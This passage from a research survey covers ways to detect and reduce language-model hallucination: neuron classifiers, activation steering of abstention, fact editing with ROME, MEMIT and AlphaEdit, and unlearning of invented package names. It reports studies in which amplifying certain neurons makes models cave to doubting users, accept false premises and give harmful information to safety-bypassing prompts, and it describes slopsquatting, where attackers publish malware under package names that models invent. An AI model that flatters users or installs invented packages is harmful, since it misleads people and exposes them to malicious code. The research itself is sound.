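| Gemma-3-27B | Selected | 83.6% | 68.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Random | 65.2% | 58.5% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Selected | 70.1% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 56.1% | 53.0% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The selected neurons usually did much better than random ones, including on subjects outside their training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, they did worse than random ones on questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Random neurons also did better than chance on most tests, so at least some information about whether an answer is true lies outside the selected set.

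A detector like this could be useful without any change to the model. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 trivia questions right, and the detector is 83.6% accurate on both right and wrong answers. Withholding every answer it flags would remove about 42 of the 50 wrong answers and 8 of the 50 right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers would be about 16%. At the 68.6% accuracy measured on NQ-Open, the same filter would remove about 34 wrong answers and 16 right ones, leaving an error rate of about 31%.

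### A wider tendency to comply

Gao and colleagues suspected that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. They tested this by changing α and measuring how often the models:

- accepted a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a cat's feathers
- followed misleading information in the prompt
- abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it
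- gave harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around safety training.

All four behaviours generally became more common as α increased, and smaller models changed more than larger ones. The pattern was uneven. As α increased, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubting users more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification can push a model's internal state outside its usual range.

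Less compliance is not always an improvement. In the test of misleading information, a model is compliant if it answers from the supplied text rather than from its training. Someone who asks for a summary of a report wants the model to do that, so suppressing these neurons could cause closed-domain errors. The four tests also don't measure how often suppression turns false answers to ordinary factual questions into abstentions. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, because reducing hallucination has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful.

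They also applied the classifiers, without retraining them, to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers still separated true answers from false ones better than chance, and post-training had changed the selected neurons relatively little. These results suggest that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining, but they don't explain why base models hallucinate, since the theorems on rare facts hold regardless of a model's internal structure.

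### Do the neurons hold up under re-examination?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only four to nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, they got an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, so detection replicated, though only weakly on NQ-Open.

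The identity of the neurons was much less certain. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron outside the selection. A sparse classifier may give all the weight to one of two correlated neurons and none to the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Consistent with this, refitting the classifier on resampled data produced sets of neurons that shared, on average, only 45 to 69% of their combined members. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons. Switching off one member of a correlated group may also achieve little, because the others can still carry the same information.

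Cavus and colleagues then switched off nine neurons in Gemma and tested it on 500 TriviaQA questions, using five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Their scoring rule counts any response containing an explicit refusal as incorrect, so this result can't show whether guesses became abstentions. The 52.8% of responses scored as incorrect after suppression could all have been false statements, or they could have been 30% false statements and 22.8% abstentions, as shares of all responses. The model would be worse in the first case, but in the second, fewer false statements might justify the lower accuracy.

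The evidence that these particular neurons caused the drop is also weak. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop occurred without targeting the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test compares the suppressed model with the normal one, not with the random-neuron control. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with suppression and to 46.7% with doubling. If truthfulness simply rose or fell with these neurons' activations, we might expect suppression and doubling to have opposite effects.

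Cavus and colleagues' experiment differed from the original in several ways. Gao and colleagues' selection in Gemma-3-4B amounts to about 35 neurons, roughly four times as many as Cavus and colleagues selected. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues describe selecting every neuron with a non-zero weight, which could include some that are more active during true answers. Gao and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions after suppression, so their method favoured neurons that could be suppressed without losing many right answers. Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty and did not test whether suppression damaged other abilities.

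Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, fitted separate classifiers for six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subjects they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other subjects. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity it associated with errors in code was more common during correct moral judgements.

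Vaddi and Vaddi's test is harder than transfer between sets of factual questions, where Cavus and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.868. Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks ask the model to label the mood of financial news or to decide whether code has a security flaw. A wrong label has little in common with an invented birthday, so poor transfer between such tasks doesn't rule out a shared signal for invented facts.

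When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three of the models, the error rate rose by an average of 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Tripling the neurons' activations had no clear effect either. They conclude that the neurons are useful for identifying hallucination but not effective for controlling it.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Components other than neurons are also candidates for a switch. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, or latent, has a direction in activation space, and many latents correspond to recognisable ideas.

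The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some latents were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a "known" latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and an "unknown" latent to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

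To test whether a latent affects behaviour, they used activation steering, which adds its direction to the model's internal state as it reads the question:

new state = old state + α × d

Here d is the latent's direction and α is the steering strength. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" latent made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the "known" latent only slightly reduced refusals overall, but it led the model to invent details about a player who didn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

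The latents came from the base model but affected the post-trained one, which suggests that post-training used an existing signal. They also changed how the model looked up facts. The "unknown" latent reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude in 2025. In their account, a circuit that leads to "I don't know" is active by default, and features that respond to known entities switch it off. They suggest that many hallucinations occur when these features switch it off by mistake. A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. For instance, Adam Kalai's name appears on many papers, but his birthday may appear in very few documents. A signal that responded only to his name would make the model more likely to answer both "What does Adam Kalai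 study?" and "When was he born?"

### Strong steering and ordinary behaviour

A signal that can force a model to abstain may not be what normally makes it abstain. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as large as the model's internal state at that layer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the "unknown" latent, but found abstention hardly changed when they kept the latent within its range on ordinary questions.

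They also matched each question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity and copied the latent's value from one question to the other. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of the unknown questions and 10% of the known ones, a difference of 50 points. If copying the "unknown" value into the known questions raised abstention there to 15%, it would reproduce 5 of those points, or 10% of the difference. In the experiment, copying either published latent reproduced only a small fraction of the difference, so most of the model's ordinary decision to abstain must depend on something else.

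Che and Li then tried a broader signal, the difference between a model's average activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this signal strongly affected abstention but removing it had only a weak effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the signal had a stronger effect than adding it. A method that works as a switch in one model may therefore fail in another.

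A model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. In another test, Che and Li set the "known" latent to the value it would have had for the common name while the model processed the alias. This did not recover the lost accuracy, so making a name seem familiar was not enough to bring back the facts associated with it.

### Steering abstention and calibration

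*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B, which could choose an answer or abstain. The researchers derived a steering direction by comparing the model's activations on questions where it was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with its activations on questions where it was not. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. As the steering changed from low to high confidence, the model's confidence shifted from the abstention option to the answers.

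This is strong evidence that confidence affects abstention, but it doesn't show that steering improves calibration. Steering a model towards high confidence gives it no new facts. If the model was well calibrated before, raising its confidence without raising its accuracy makes it overconfident. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's 2026 replication in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature did not improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucination.

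Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why models answer even when their activations contain signs that they should not. For each question, they compared the model's scores for possible first tokens of its response:

margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin favours answering. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. The researchers traced the decision to a median of 5.2% of the attention heads and feed-forward networks. Components in earlier layers raised the margin, and components in later layers lowered it, often by too little to reverse the decision. The forum post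 *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* likewise reports that Llama 3.1 8B's representation of whether a question is answerable is separate from its tendency to abstain.

In these models, amplification was much better at reducing caution than at increasing it. Making the components that favour answering ten times stronger almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but making those that favour abstaining even 1,000 times stronger left the rate of unsupported answers largely unchanged.

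Nguyen and colleagues had more success reading the components than amplifying them. They trained a small classifier on the components' activations to decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the margin and led to 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. However, a decision counted as accurate if the model answered an answerable question, even if its answer was wrong. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document, unlike questions about a rare fact that the model never learned.

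### Models that describe images

Models that describe images often mention objects that are not there. The bound for calibrated models does not apply to these errors, because the image supplies the facts. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suppressed the 15% of attention heads in each layer of LLaVA that attended least to the image. The model mentioned fewer absent objects, but its descriptions became shorter and its F1 score fell. F1 rewards both naming only objects that are present and naming as many of them as possible, so the lower score means that the reduction in false mentions did not make up for the real objects left out. An alternative method, which corrects weak heads by mixing in the attention pattern of the best head in the same layer, cut the share of captions that mention an absent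 object from 47% to 23%.

Suppression appeared to do less harm on yes/no questions about whether an object is present. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) scaled down selected components in five models and reduced false claims that an object was present by 40 to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. But where accuracy did not rise despite fewer wrong "yes" answers, wrong "no" answers must have become more common. The same change reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the models but had little effect on errors about attributes, such as colour, in most of them.

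### What a switch could do in principle

An intervention that lowers the margin for answering over abstaining by the same amount on every question only makes the model more cautious. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, with margins of 5 and 2, and two false ones, with margins of 3 and 1. Lowering every margin by 2.5 makes it abstain on one false answer and one correct one. Lowering them by 4 removes both false answers but also loses a correct one. No uniform reduction can remove both false answers and keep both correct ones, because the false answer with a margin of 3 outranks the correct answer with a margin of 2. To do that, the intervention has to respond to something that distinguishes those two answers.

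A switch that identified wrong answers perfectly could replace each one with an abstention. Like other honest abstention, this would reduce the model's generative calibration but would not necessarily affect its confidence calibration.

The same switch might help a model retrieve a fact it has stored but fails to recall, although Che and Li's test with aliases gives no sign of this. But it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, which has to come from outside the model, through a database, further training or an edit to its weights.

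## Does editing single facts reduce hallucination without spoiling confidence?

Editing a model's weights can supply a fact the model never learned, which suppressing neurons cannot do. An edit often changes the answer to one question, but the new answer frequently fails to carry over to questions that depend on it, and it can turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. Large numbers of edits can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Editing works one fact at a time, while the theorems on rare facts concern an enormous number of them.

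### How ROME changes one fact

Locate-then-edit methods find where a model seems to store a fact and change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" begins with an experiment called causal tracing. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded its internal states. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. At that token, the feed-forward networks of the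 middle layers mattered much more than attention.

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first turns the model's internal state into a list of neuron activations, k, and the second, W, turns those activations into the output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key that identifies a subject and v is a value that encodes facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

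1. It computes a key, k\*, by averaging the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

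The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the researchers want and the one the layer produces now. The matrix C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*.

The same change affects every other subject whose key overlaps with k\*. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) then receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle, and a subject with the key (0, 1) receives none.

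A successful edit doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit four layers of the model GPT-J, ranging from the 5th to the 20th, and the edits succeeded 94 to 100% of the time.

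### Editing thousands of facts

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, write its goal for each layer as minimising

λ Σ ‖Ŵk₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖²

The first sum covers keys k₀ whose outputs should stay the same, and the second covers the new facts, each with a key kₑ and a value vₑ. The number λ sets the balance between them. MEMIT therefore allows small errors in both sums, whereas ROME requires an exact match for its one new fact. MEMIT can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods, but "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" still need separate edits.

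*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection that removes any part of the update that would affect a chosen sample of existing knowledge. In the example above, protecting the subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) confines the update to the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), so that subject's output no longer changes. But the update must be larger to have its full effect on the Space Needle, and an unprotected subject with the key (0.6, −0.8) now receives 120% of the intended change instead of 60%. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for harmless updates, but the guarantee still covers only the knowledge in the sample.

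Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer for 99% of the edited facts, but it preferred the original answer for only 69% of closely related facts, down from 89%. Performance remained stable through 3,000 edits, the most that the original paper had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000.

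Gupta and colleagues trace part of the damage to growth in the size of the edited matrices. Over thousands of edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT increased their size more than tenfold and AlphaEdit roughly doubled it, so the edited layers increasingly overrode the rest of the model. By limiting this growth and ending the search for each v\* earlier, the researchers made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's average score on six general language tasks.

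Another explanation is that an edit distorts how the model represents related things. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small model on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings. The model's internal states formed matching rings, which a single edit could distort or destroy. Moving an entity further from its original place did more damage. Replacing a wrong answer with a similar one may therefore do less harm than changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris.

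### Correcting errors that models really make

Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris makes it less accurate, and such edits are typical of the field's tests. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, always replaces a true answer with a false one. Other popular datasets use true answers, but the model may already give them. Before any editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37 to 61% of the questions in three such datasets.

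Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions and put them to three models. For each model, they kept about 2,000 questions where its answer disagreed with the database. Accuracy on these questions was 0% before editing, so any right answer afterwards was a gain.

Editing corrected many of the errors, but fewer than the older tests had suggested. One fine-tuning method, FT-M, had scored almost 100% on the older tests but corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's score dropped similarly. The two most successful methods did not change the model's weights. One stored corrections in a separate memory, and the other put the right fact in the prompt.

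The corrections also carried over poorly to related questions. If an edit corrects the name of OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the model's answer to "Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born?" should also change, from Russia to Poland. On such questions, most methods left the models less accurate than before editing. Only putting the fact in the prompt brought even a marginal improvement.

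Huang and colleagues also asked the edited models other questions about the same subject, such as who runs OpenAI. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. Some of the original answers may have been wrong, so a changed answer is not necessarily a new error, but editing one fact should not change most of the others.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer editors on 1,000 true answers. Evaluators often give the model the earlier tokens of the right answer as it writes, so that one wrong token doesn't spoil the rest. Tested this way, Llama 3 8B scored 96% after AlphaEdit, 94% after RLEdit and 90% after UltraEdit. When it had to write the whole answer itself, the scores fell to 78%, 73% and 59%, compared with 18% before editing.

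They then asked the model to choose between the right answer and the one it had originally given. In one set of results, it chose the right answer 34% of the time before editing, 79% after AlphaEdit, 42% after RLEdit and 37% after UltraEdit. RLEdit and UltraEdit had taught the model to write many answers that it would not choose over its original ones. When they replaced the corrections with false answers and then restored the corrections, AlphaEdit's score was 57%, so later edits did not simply undo earlier ones.

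### When the edited answer intrudes

ROME identifies a fact mainly by its subject. It takes the key from the last token of the subject's name, which the model may process before the words that specify which fact is wanted. This helps explain why an edited answer can appear in response to other questions about the same subject.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues measured how much an edited answer intrudes on other questions about the same subject in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024). Suppose an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. "When was Microsoft founded?" still calls for a date, so the model should give "Steve Jobs" almost no probability. On questions like this, GPT-J's average probability for the edited answer rose from 0.6% to 54% after ROME and to 33% after MEMIT. Its probability for the right answer fell from 7% to about 2% after ROME and about 3% after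 MEMIT.

On questions that kept the relation but changed the subject, such as who founded Amazon, the edited answer's probability rose only to 2.5% after ROME and 1% after MEMIT. This fits the view that the subject's name is the main trigger for the edited answer. A test that asks only about other subjects can therefore miss the problem.

An edited model may give the new answer whatever the question is, and this intrusion makes it harder to combine facts. He, Chen and colleagues edited the first of two facts that GPT-J needed to answer a question. After an edit in layer 5, the model got that fact right 92.5% of the time and the other fact 90.8% of the time, but answered the combined question correctly only 28.3% of the time. They attribute part of the gap to intrusion. Another possible cause is that the model looks up the second fact in a layer before the edited one. Inserting copies of the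 edited fact in six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but on the CounterFact benchmark it reduced the share of neighbouring facts left unchanged from 76% to 17%.

### Can a model be underconfident and still insist on the edited answer?

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of ten edited models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took the probability a model assigned to an answer as its confidence in that answer. The edits were counterfactual, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the edit.

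Before editing, the post-trained Llama 3 8B answered reworded questions from one dataset with 20.5% accuracy and an average confidence of 24.3%. After editing with ROME, its accuracy was 64.2% and its average confidence 55.6%. It went from overconfident by 3.8 points to underconfident by 8.6, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.089. When the test used the exact wording of the edit, accuracy was 98.8% and average confidence 92.5%.

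Most models that ROME edited successfully shifted toward underconfidence, though not all became worse calibrated. Post-training often makes models overconfident, which editing can partly offset. In the post-trained version of Llama 2 7B, editing reduced calibration error on the reworded questions from 0.107 to 0.066. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing causes underconfidence because it is designed only to make the new answer the most probable one, not to match its probability to its accuracy.

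Gupta and colleagues found that edited facts received average probabilities of 65 to 99%, compared with 39 to 52% for facts that the unedited models recalled, and they call this overfitting. The two findings seem opposite because this one compares the probabilities with those of recalled facts, while the other compares them with accuracy. A probability of 92.5% is unusually high for a recalled fact, but too low for an answer that is right 98.8% of the time.

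Intrusion can also coexist with underconfidence, because the two occur on different questions. Suppose a model gives an edited answer with 55% confidence both when a user rewords the original question and when a user asks something else about the same subject. The answer is right for 64% of the reworded questions and none of the others, so the model is underconfident by 9 percentage points on the reworded questions and overconfident by 55 points on the others.

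Rescaling the model's confidence cannot fix both errors, because the edited model gives the same confidence to answers that are correct at very different rates. Raising every 55% to 64% would correct its confidence on the reworded questions but make the intrusions worse.

Later edits can also lower a model's confidence in an edited fact. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) used AlphaEdit to teach a small Llama model unusual facts about household objects. As they made up to 200 further, unrelated edits, the probability of an earlier edited answer gradually fell, although that answer usually remained the model's first choice.

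### Confidence about facts that nobody edited

A thousand edits can also make a model worse at judging evidence about facts outside the edited set. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits from CounterFact to Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on 174 other facts that it had answered correctly and confidently before the edits. Each question came with a passage that matched the model's answer, gave a genuine update, or made a false claim, sometimes with an unsupported appeal to authority.

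Anand measured how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other by the difference between their log-probabilities, and used this as the confidence score for a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so an increase of 0.107 means that this average rose by 10.7 percentage points.

The table shows the results and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small, low-rank change to the weights. Anand used cautious LoRA settings here.

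| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Expected calibration error | Increase in area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 0.296 | 0 |
| Random noise, matched in size to an edit | 62.5% | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75% | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.311 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 37.25% | 0.483 | 0.088 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.273 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA didn't change the model's accuracy on MMLU and barely changed its calibration error, but it made the model much worse at separating its good decisions from its bad ones. Among the quarter of decisions the model was most confident in, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. General damage doesn't explain this well, because random noise that ruined the model's MMLU score did less harm to this ability.

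On average, editing with LoRA made the model more likely to keep its remembered answer, while editing with MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage. Either change can help, the first when the passage is false and the second when it contains a genuine update. The harm came from the model responding more similarly to false passages and genuine updates.

The phrase "without costing it accuracy" in the paper's full title applies only to the exam. When Anand gave the model three retrieved documents for each question, including a stale one and a misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. He deliberately built a conflict into every question, so ordinary searches would probably cause fewer errors. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Mistral 7B, reordering the same 1,000 edits changed the increase for LoRA from 0.047 to 0.149.

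AlphaEdit's low calibration error does not count in its favour, because its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from random guessing. In two other runs, with the edits in a different order, accuracy was 24.5% and 51.75%. Anand used the published settings, and the edits still appeared successful. A model can therefore pass tests that check only the edited facts and their neighbours after losing most of its general ability.

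### Can an edited model still say "I don't know"?

None of these studies measured how often an edited model abstains when asked about unedited facts it doesn't know. Anand's model always had two candidate answers, and the risk-coverage curve shows what would happen if a separate program withheld the doubtful ones. Suresh and Hariharan found that thousands of edits weakened refusals on a safety test, but that test covered dangerous requests rather than questions the model couldn't answer.

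Gu and colleagues came closest to testing this by adding an "uncertain" option to their multiple-choice questions. The model chose that option much more often after editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit. But the questions covered facts the edits were meant to teach, so the extra uncertainty was a failure of the edits, not useful abstention.

Ferrando and colleagues found signals in models that respond to familiar names and make an answer more likely. An edit that adds an obscure person's birthday might strengthen such a signal, so that the model also invents the person's birthplace. To test this, researchers could correct one fact about each of 1,000 obscure people, then ask for other details that the model had declined to give before the edit. They would also need to ask about people whose facts they had not edited, to see whether any change went beyond the edited names.

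### Three thousand edits against a million facts

Suppose a model's training data left out a million facts that users ask about equally often, and together these account for 20% of all questions. That 20% is the missing mass. If 3,000 edits all worked perfectly and harmed nothing, they would cover

3,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.3%

of the missing mass, reducing it from 20% to 19.94%. A model that guessed whenever it lacked the answer would still be wrong on nearly 20% of questions. With 10,000 edits, the missing mass would fall to 19.8%.

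Small side effects could cancel such a gain. Suppose the other 80% of questions concern four million facts that the model gets right, and users also ask about these equally often. Damaging 3,000 of those facts, or 0.075%, would then undo the benefit.

The number of edits may not remain the main limit, since Gu and colleagues mention methods that can make a million. But each edit requires someone who already has the right answer, while abstention requires only a sign that the model lacks it. Anyone with a million right answers could also put them in a database, which would avoid the side effects of editing weights and make later corrections easier. BOUND edits weights to suppress a whole class of outputs, which avoids working fact by fact but does not supply missing facts.

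In theory, editing has one advantage over abstention: a successful edit gives the model information that its training data lacked, so it can reduce falsehoods without making the model's output less like real text. Editing is most useful when many questions concern a few missing facts, as when a well-known company appoints a new chief scientist after training ends. If 3,000 such facts accounted for half of the missing mass, perfect edits would cut it from 20% to 10%. The same number of edits would help far less with facts such as strangers' birthdays, because each one matters to very few users.

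## Can false outputs be unlearned, and what does the model say instead?

Unlearning is further training that makes chosen outputs less likely. It has greatly reduced one kind of falsehood, the invention of software packages, which anyone can detect by checking the names against a public list. But making one answer less likely makes others more likely, so unless training also favours a right answer or "I don't know", the model may produce another false answer. When developers use unlearning to delete true knowledge, the model may likewise fabricate a replacement.

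### Training in reverse

Developers mostly use unlearning to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. They collect a forget set of unwanted outputs, usually with a retain set of outputs to preserve, and minimise

forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets the balance between the two.

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. It reverses the sign of the log loss, so it minimises log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. This logarithm has no lower bound, so the training never reaches a minimum. Halving a probability from 1% to 0.5% lowers the loss as much as halving it from 100% to 50%, so the training keeps reducing the probability of responses that the model would almost never give. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tried gradient ascent on a small Llama model that had learned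 facts about invented authors. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as a response becomes rarer. It minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ), where r = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the original model and β controls how quickly the push fades. Compared with gradient ascent, the push is multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). This factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it drops to about 0.02 once the response is a hundred times less likely than it was. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at that point, so NPO behaves much more like gradient ascent.

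### Where the probability goes

Neither loss specifies what the model should say instead. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and we suppress the first. If gradient ascent acted directly on the scores behind these probabilities, one step of size 1 would change them to about 30%, 59% and 11%. The second response gains 19 of the 20 percentage points that the first loses, compared with 16 if they were shared in proportion to the alternatives' original probabilities. The step raises each alternative's score by an amount equal to its probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

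Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. In language models, the most likely alternatives to a suppressed answer are often paraphrases of it. When asked what language an invented author wrote in, a model originally answered that she typically wrote in English to reach a global audience. Using NPO to suppress that sentence cut its probability from 98% to 6%, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." Li and colleagues also tracked groups of responses during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning to the suppressed answers.

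The proposed remedy is to suppress the model's own most confident answers along with the original target. On the smallest model, this scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability, compared with 0.58 for NPO. It makes paraphrases of the target less likely, but it still doesn't direct the probability toward a true answer.

For a fact the model never learned, most of the alternatives are false. Suppose a model asked for a stranger's birthday replies "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. Its falsehood rate is

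90% × 364/365 = 89.8%

Now suppose unlearning removes 100 of the wrong dates completely, and the remaining responses share the lost probability in proportion. The removed dates accounted for 24.7% of the model's responses and the other 264 wrong dates for 65.1%. The new falsehood rate is

65.1% / (100% − 24.7%) = 86.4%

The probability of IDK rises only from 10% to 13.3%, and that of the right date from 0.25% to 0.33%. We would have to remove about 330 of the 364 wrong dates to halve the falsehood rate. If training instead moved all the probability of the first 100 dates to IDK, the falsehood rate would fall to 65.1%.

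Gradient ascent might give IDK somewhat more probability than proportional sharing does, since IDK is the most likely single response in this example. But we would still have to start again for the next stranger, whose birthday could be one of the dates we removed for the first.

### Invented software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for a person or an AI agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

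Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, cite a 2026 re-evaluation in which frontier models had not improved on the rates in the first large study, and some invented names came up in every model tested. They propose a method called Adaptive Unlearning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and then lists the packages the code needs. A program checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's list.
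2. The program sorts the tokens of the list into three groups: invented package names, real package names and everything else.
3. Training applies NPO to the invented names and the ordinary prediction loss to the other two groups. It passes over the same saved responses several times before collecting new ones.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords the original prompt, and the loop continues with the new version.

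The total loss gives the invented names a weight of 1.25 and each of the other groups a weight of 1. In an early version, the third group had no loss, and the model's coding ability deteriorated severely. Without rewording, 10.7% of the names the model produced in testing were invented, compared with 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt and 6.3% with ten.

The table shows results for two DeepSeek coding models. The coding average covers four sets of programming problems. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, in nats. It is zero if the model's probabilities haven't changed.

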